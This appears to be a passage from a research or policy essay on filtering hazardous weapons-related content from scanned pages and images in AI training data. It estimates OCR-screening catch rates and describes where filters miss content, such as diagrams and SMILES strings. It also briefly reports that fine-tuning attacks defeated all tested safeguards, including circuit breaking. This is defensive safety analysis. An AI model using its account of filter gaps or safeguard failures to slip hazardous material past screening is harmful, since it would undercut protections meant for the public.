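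Cost is a weak objection on the text route, where screening the 4.9 billion pages that Hugging Face's files probably contain adds about $11,000. On the pixel route, the developer also has to pay about $0.92 million for OCR, and whether that is good value depends on how common hazardous pages are. If one page in 100,000 is hazardous and screening catches half of them, each page caught would cost about $38. If only one in ten million is hazardous, each would cost about $3,800 at the same catch rate. A company that spends far more on training may accept even that, but it could reasonably ask whether the money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

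### Multiplying the stages

The share of hazardous scanned pages that a filter catches is the product of three factors:

$$\text{caught} = \text{sent to OCR} \times \text{converted} \times \text{flagged}$$

Each factor is a share of the pages that passed the previous stage. The table is an illustrative example for a corpus built like FinePDFs, with a hazard classifier added at the end.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
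|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous scans sent to OCR | 71% | 85% | 95% | Assumed |
| Of those, converted to text | 86% | 86% | 86% | Measured, for files |
| Of those, flagged by the classifier | 38% | 80% | 95% | Assumed |
| **Caught overall** | **23%** | **59%** | **78%** | Product |

The low value in the first row assumes that the classifier Hugging Face used to choose files for OCR had equal precision and recall. Hugging Face tuned it for higher recall but didn't publish the figure, so 85% is a guess.

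The second row is the share of files that Hugging Face's OCR turned into usable transcripts. It is the only measured factor, and it covers files on every subject. Hazardous pages could be harder to convert than average if many are faint old typescripts, or easier if many are recent slides.

In the third row, the high value is a little below the recall of O'Brien's blocklist, which the team tested on clean text. The blocklist was only the first stage of O'Brien's filter. The low value is the earlier estimate for a page where two long listed terms each appear once. The middle value is a guess.

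The classifier stage limits the result most. It has the lowest middle value and by far the widest range. With the other two factors at their middle values, moving this one from low to high raises the overall share from 28% to 70%, while doing the same with the first factor raises it only from 49% to 66%. Even a perfect classifier would catch no more than 73%, because the other pages never reach it.

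A page that the filter doesn't catch won't necessarily end up in the training data. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 hazardous scanned pages and the middle values apply:

| What happens to the page | Pages | Text route | Pixel route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 587 | Removed | Removed |
| Converted but not flagged | 146 | Model trains on the transcript | Model trains on the image |
| OCR fails | 117 | Drops out | Model trains on the image |
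| Never sent to OCR | 150 | Little or no text to train on | Model trains on the image |

The model would therefore train on good transcripts of only about 146 of the pages on the text route. It would train on 413 on the pixel route, unless the developer holds back every page without a usable transcript. That rule would remove the 117 failed pages and any of the 150 unsent pages that have no text layer, leaving between 146 and 296. For comparison, raising the classifier's recall from 80% to 95% would catch another 110 pages.

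Holding back unread pages also removes a lot of harmless material, so the developer could try reading those pages with a second system before excluding them.

### What OCR cannot pass on

Some pages convey meaning through drawings or other non-text content that OCR can't describe, so a classifier that screens only the transcript will miss it. This is mainly a problem when a developer trains on page images, because training only on transcripts leaves that content out of the model's training data too.

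Diagrams lose the most when software reduces them to text. Suppose the laboratory safety manual has a drawing of the pipes behind an emergency eyewash. OCR might return "valve", "filter", "drain" and "eyewash", which is enough for a blocklist match, but not the arrows and lines that show how to connect the parts. The words hint at the subject, but the classifier can't use them to tell a working design from a list of spare parts. If the drawing labels the parts with letters and the key is on another page, the text may not even hint at the subject.

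Ordinary OCR usually returns only the letters of the atoms from a drawing of a chemical structure, or nothing. Recognition software can convert some of these drawings to a line of characters, and DeepSeek-OCR's training included this task. In SMILES, a common notation for molecules, ethanol is "CCO". A blocklist that contains the word "ethanol" won't match that string, and a classifier trained on prose may not recognise it. Adding "CCO" to the blocklist isn't enough, because "OCC" is also valid SMILES for ethanol. A developer would need chemistry software to convert each string to a standard form and look it up.

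A photograph of apparatus may contain no writing for OCR to read. If its caption or the surrounding page reveals the subject, a filter that removes whole pages will remove the photograph too. The risk is greater when a photograph has been separated from its page, for example in a collection of images with short captions.

Lecture slides often depend on what the speaker says. A slide might show only a picture and the words "Step 3". A slide deck on its own doesn't include the speech, so the filter can't screen it, but the model can't learn it from that file either. Video is harder to screen because a developer may train on the frames and the speech together. OpenAI reports more than a million hours of video, represented partly through transcripts and captions. A developer with such data could combine the words on each slide with what the speaker says while it is on screen, and run the hazard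 classifier on the combined text. Screening the two separately could miss a procedure that is split between them.

### Judging the page image directly

A developer can also have a vision-language model assign a hazard score to a page image without producing a transcript. This can cover drawings and photographs, and it removes the risk that the blocklist misses a page because OCR misread a word.

Using a model to judge page images directly needn't cost more than OCR. Both methods have to process the image, but an OCR model then has to write out the whole page, while a judge can answer in one token. A judge of the same size should therefore be faster. At August 2026 prices, ten-token verdicts on a million pages from a leading general-purpose model would cost $150 to $500, a hundredth of the price of 1,000-token transcripts. Both prices exclude the charge for reading the images.

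OCR has the advantage if the developer screens more than once. When the definition of hazardous content changes, a new text classifier can screen the saved transcripts with little compute, while a direct judge has to process every image again. The developer can also use the transcripts for other tasks, such as finding duplicates or removing personal data.

Transcripts are also easier to audit. A reviewer can see which terms matched and which passage got the high score, and can search the whole corpus for similar passages. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents that their classifier flagged to check that it had found the right kind of information. With a direct judge, the reviewer has only a score and the page. The judge can write an explanation, but the explanation adds to the cost and may not reflect how the judge reached the score. But someone who audits only transcripts won't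 notice invented text or a missing column, so some checks need the original page.

A text classifier misses whatever OCR skips and anything not expressed in words, while a model that judges the image directly can overlook a few lines on a crowded page, particularly if the software shrinks the image first. In the earlier test, models scored higher when they also had the relevant passages as text, which suggests that this second weakness is real.

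A direct judge also needs testing on real training pages. A vision-language model that follows written rules could do well on generated examples but fail on real data, as Claude did in Chen's experiment. Training a model on labelled pages might work better, but text documents turned into images won't teach it to recognise dangerous drawings. That would require new labels from experts.

OCR is the better first choice for pages that are mostly writing, because the transcript is reusable and easy to check. Direct judgement makes more sense for pages where pictures fill much of the space, images with few words, and pages where the transcript seems incomplete given the amount of ink. Fairly few images would then need direct judgement.

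### The same content as ordinary web text

Much of what appears in scans probably also exists as web text. If a model can learn a procedure from a hundred web pages, removing two scanned copies will make little difference.

This objection is weaker when the text filter is good. Screening images first would make no sense without a text filter, but better text filtering makes image screening more valuable, because scans then account for a larger share of what gets through, and may be most of it. Suppose ten web pages and two scans describe the same procedure, and the text filter catches 90% of the web pages, leaving one web page and two scans. If OCR screening catches 59% of scans, the expected number of remaining copies falls from 3 to about 1.8.

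There is no good estimate of how much PDF content also exists on ordinary web pages. Hugging Face removed duplicate PDFs but didn't report this overlap. It found that small models trained on a mixture of FinePDFs and web text outperformed those trained on Nemotron-CC v2, a leading web collection. This suggests that PDFs add something useful, but the gain could come from longer or better-written documents as much as from new facts. Most of those PDFs also had a text layer, so the result is weak evidence about scans.

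Overlap between OCR transcripts and web text is probably highest for well-known subjects and lowest for old manuals, theses and internal reports that nobody has retyped. A developer could measure it by searching the web text for the procedures in a sample of OCR transcripts that the hazard classifier flags. If nearly all of them appear there, the money would be better spent improving the text filter.

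### Hazardous text in a prompt

Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but a user can still supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts from the papers they used as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. For each abstract, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only after reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A vision-language model could presumably use a scanned page in the same way, even if its developer had carefully screened the training images.

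O'Brien's team argues that a model adds little in such cases, because someone who can find the text with a search tool can read it without the model. This argument is fair for a chatbot that answers questions about a document. It is weaker for an agent that finds the documents, combines them and helps the user carry out the work, because someone who has a manual may still be unable to follow it.

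The team also tested a second safeguard, called circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the model that disrupt its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Filtered models with this safeguard failed to answer the questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards worked when an attacker both trained the model further on hazardous papers and supplied the abstract. These models took only text, so the experiment doesn't show whether circuit breaking would also work on a photograph of the same abstract.

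The objection reduces the benefit of filtering but doesn't eliminate it. A filtered model can't supply a procedure on its own to a user who doesn't know what to look for, and an attacker has to obtain good source material first. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for closed models, because a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let only trusted users' sessions search it. The scanned pages that OCR screening removes from the corpus could go into such a database, already converted to text.

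### What developers do in practice

Moderation teams have fed OCR output to text classifiers for years. In 2018, Facebook described Rosetta, a system that found and read the words in more than a billion public images and video frames a day. Classifiers then used the words, together with the images, to help find posts that broke the company's rules on hate speech. At a billion images a day, Rosetta would have needed about five days to process as many images as there are pages in Hugging Face's OCR set. However, most social-media images have far fewer words than a page of a manual, and Facebook was checking posts rather than choosing training data.

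For passages in Common Corpus that their toxicity classifier flagged, Arnett and colleagues' policy was to keep the mildly toxic ones with a content warning and have a model rewrite the worst ones before returning them to the corpus. They had good reason to save text, since public-domain material is scarce. A warning wouldn't suit hazard screening, because a model trained on the text would still learn the hazardous procedure. Rewriting could save the harmless parts of a transcript, but it can't change a page image.

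Hugging Face applied several filters to FinePDFs, but none for hazards. It used a classifier to remove spam from the English documents, which cut their number by 13.8%. It also removed duplicates, email addresses and IP addresses. Anyone who trains on FinePDFs and wants to keep weapons information out has to add a hazard filter, which can work directly on the published text.

Quality filters can also change the amount of hazardous material by accident. The instructions behind Hugging Face's spam classifier give high scores to how-to guides and instruction manuals. Hugging Face used only the bottom of the scale, to find spam, but a developer who kept only the highest-scoring documents would end up with a larger share of step-by-step procedures of every kind. The classifier behind FinePDFs-Edu, a smaller educational version of FinePDFs, favours school-level material and marks down overly advanced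 content, so it may remove some hazardous documents along with other specialist texts.

The large companies publish much less detail. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, only on text. To remove hazardous material, it reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information that it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half. GPT-4o can process images, but OpenAI doesn't say in either account whether the GPT-4o filters checked the text inside images. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive training data and gives sexual content involving minors as its example.

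The newest documents are the summaries of training data that companies publish under the EU's AI Act. They include Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Developer | Images in the training data | Filtering described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | More than a billion, including diagrams and text-bearing images | General safety filtering, with keyword rules, matching against known files and classifiers for illegal content |
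| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | More than a billion, including text and images interleaved on websites | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Photographs, diagrams and illustrations | Safety filtering, including for pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material |

None of these summaries mentions OCR or weapons information. That is weak evidence about what the companies do, because the question on the form is how they remove illegal content, and a dangerous technical document may be legal. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of Anthropic's summary, criticises it for describing the training data only at a high level. The 2025 complaint by O'Brien's team about vague filtering statements also covered Meta.

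The training experiments by O'Brien's and Chen's teams can't fill this gap because both filtered text documents. O'Brien and colleagues list models that handle more than text as future work. A direct test would train three copies of one vision-language model on the same set of page images, with a harmless subject standing in for the hazardous one. One copy would get every page, another would get only the pages that passed OCR screening, and the third would get the pages left after removing the same number at random. The researchers would then ask all three about the subject, in text and with images. O'Brien's team pretrained its whole series of 6.9-billion-parameter models under a $476,000 computing contract, so the largest companies wouldn't be the only ones able to afford a test on this scale.
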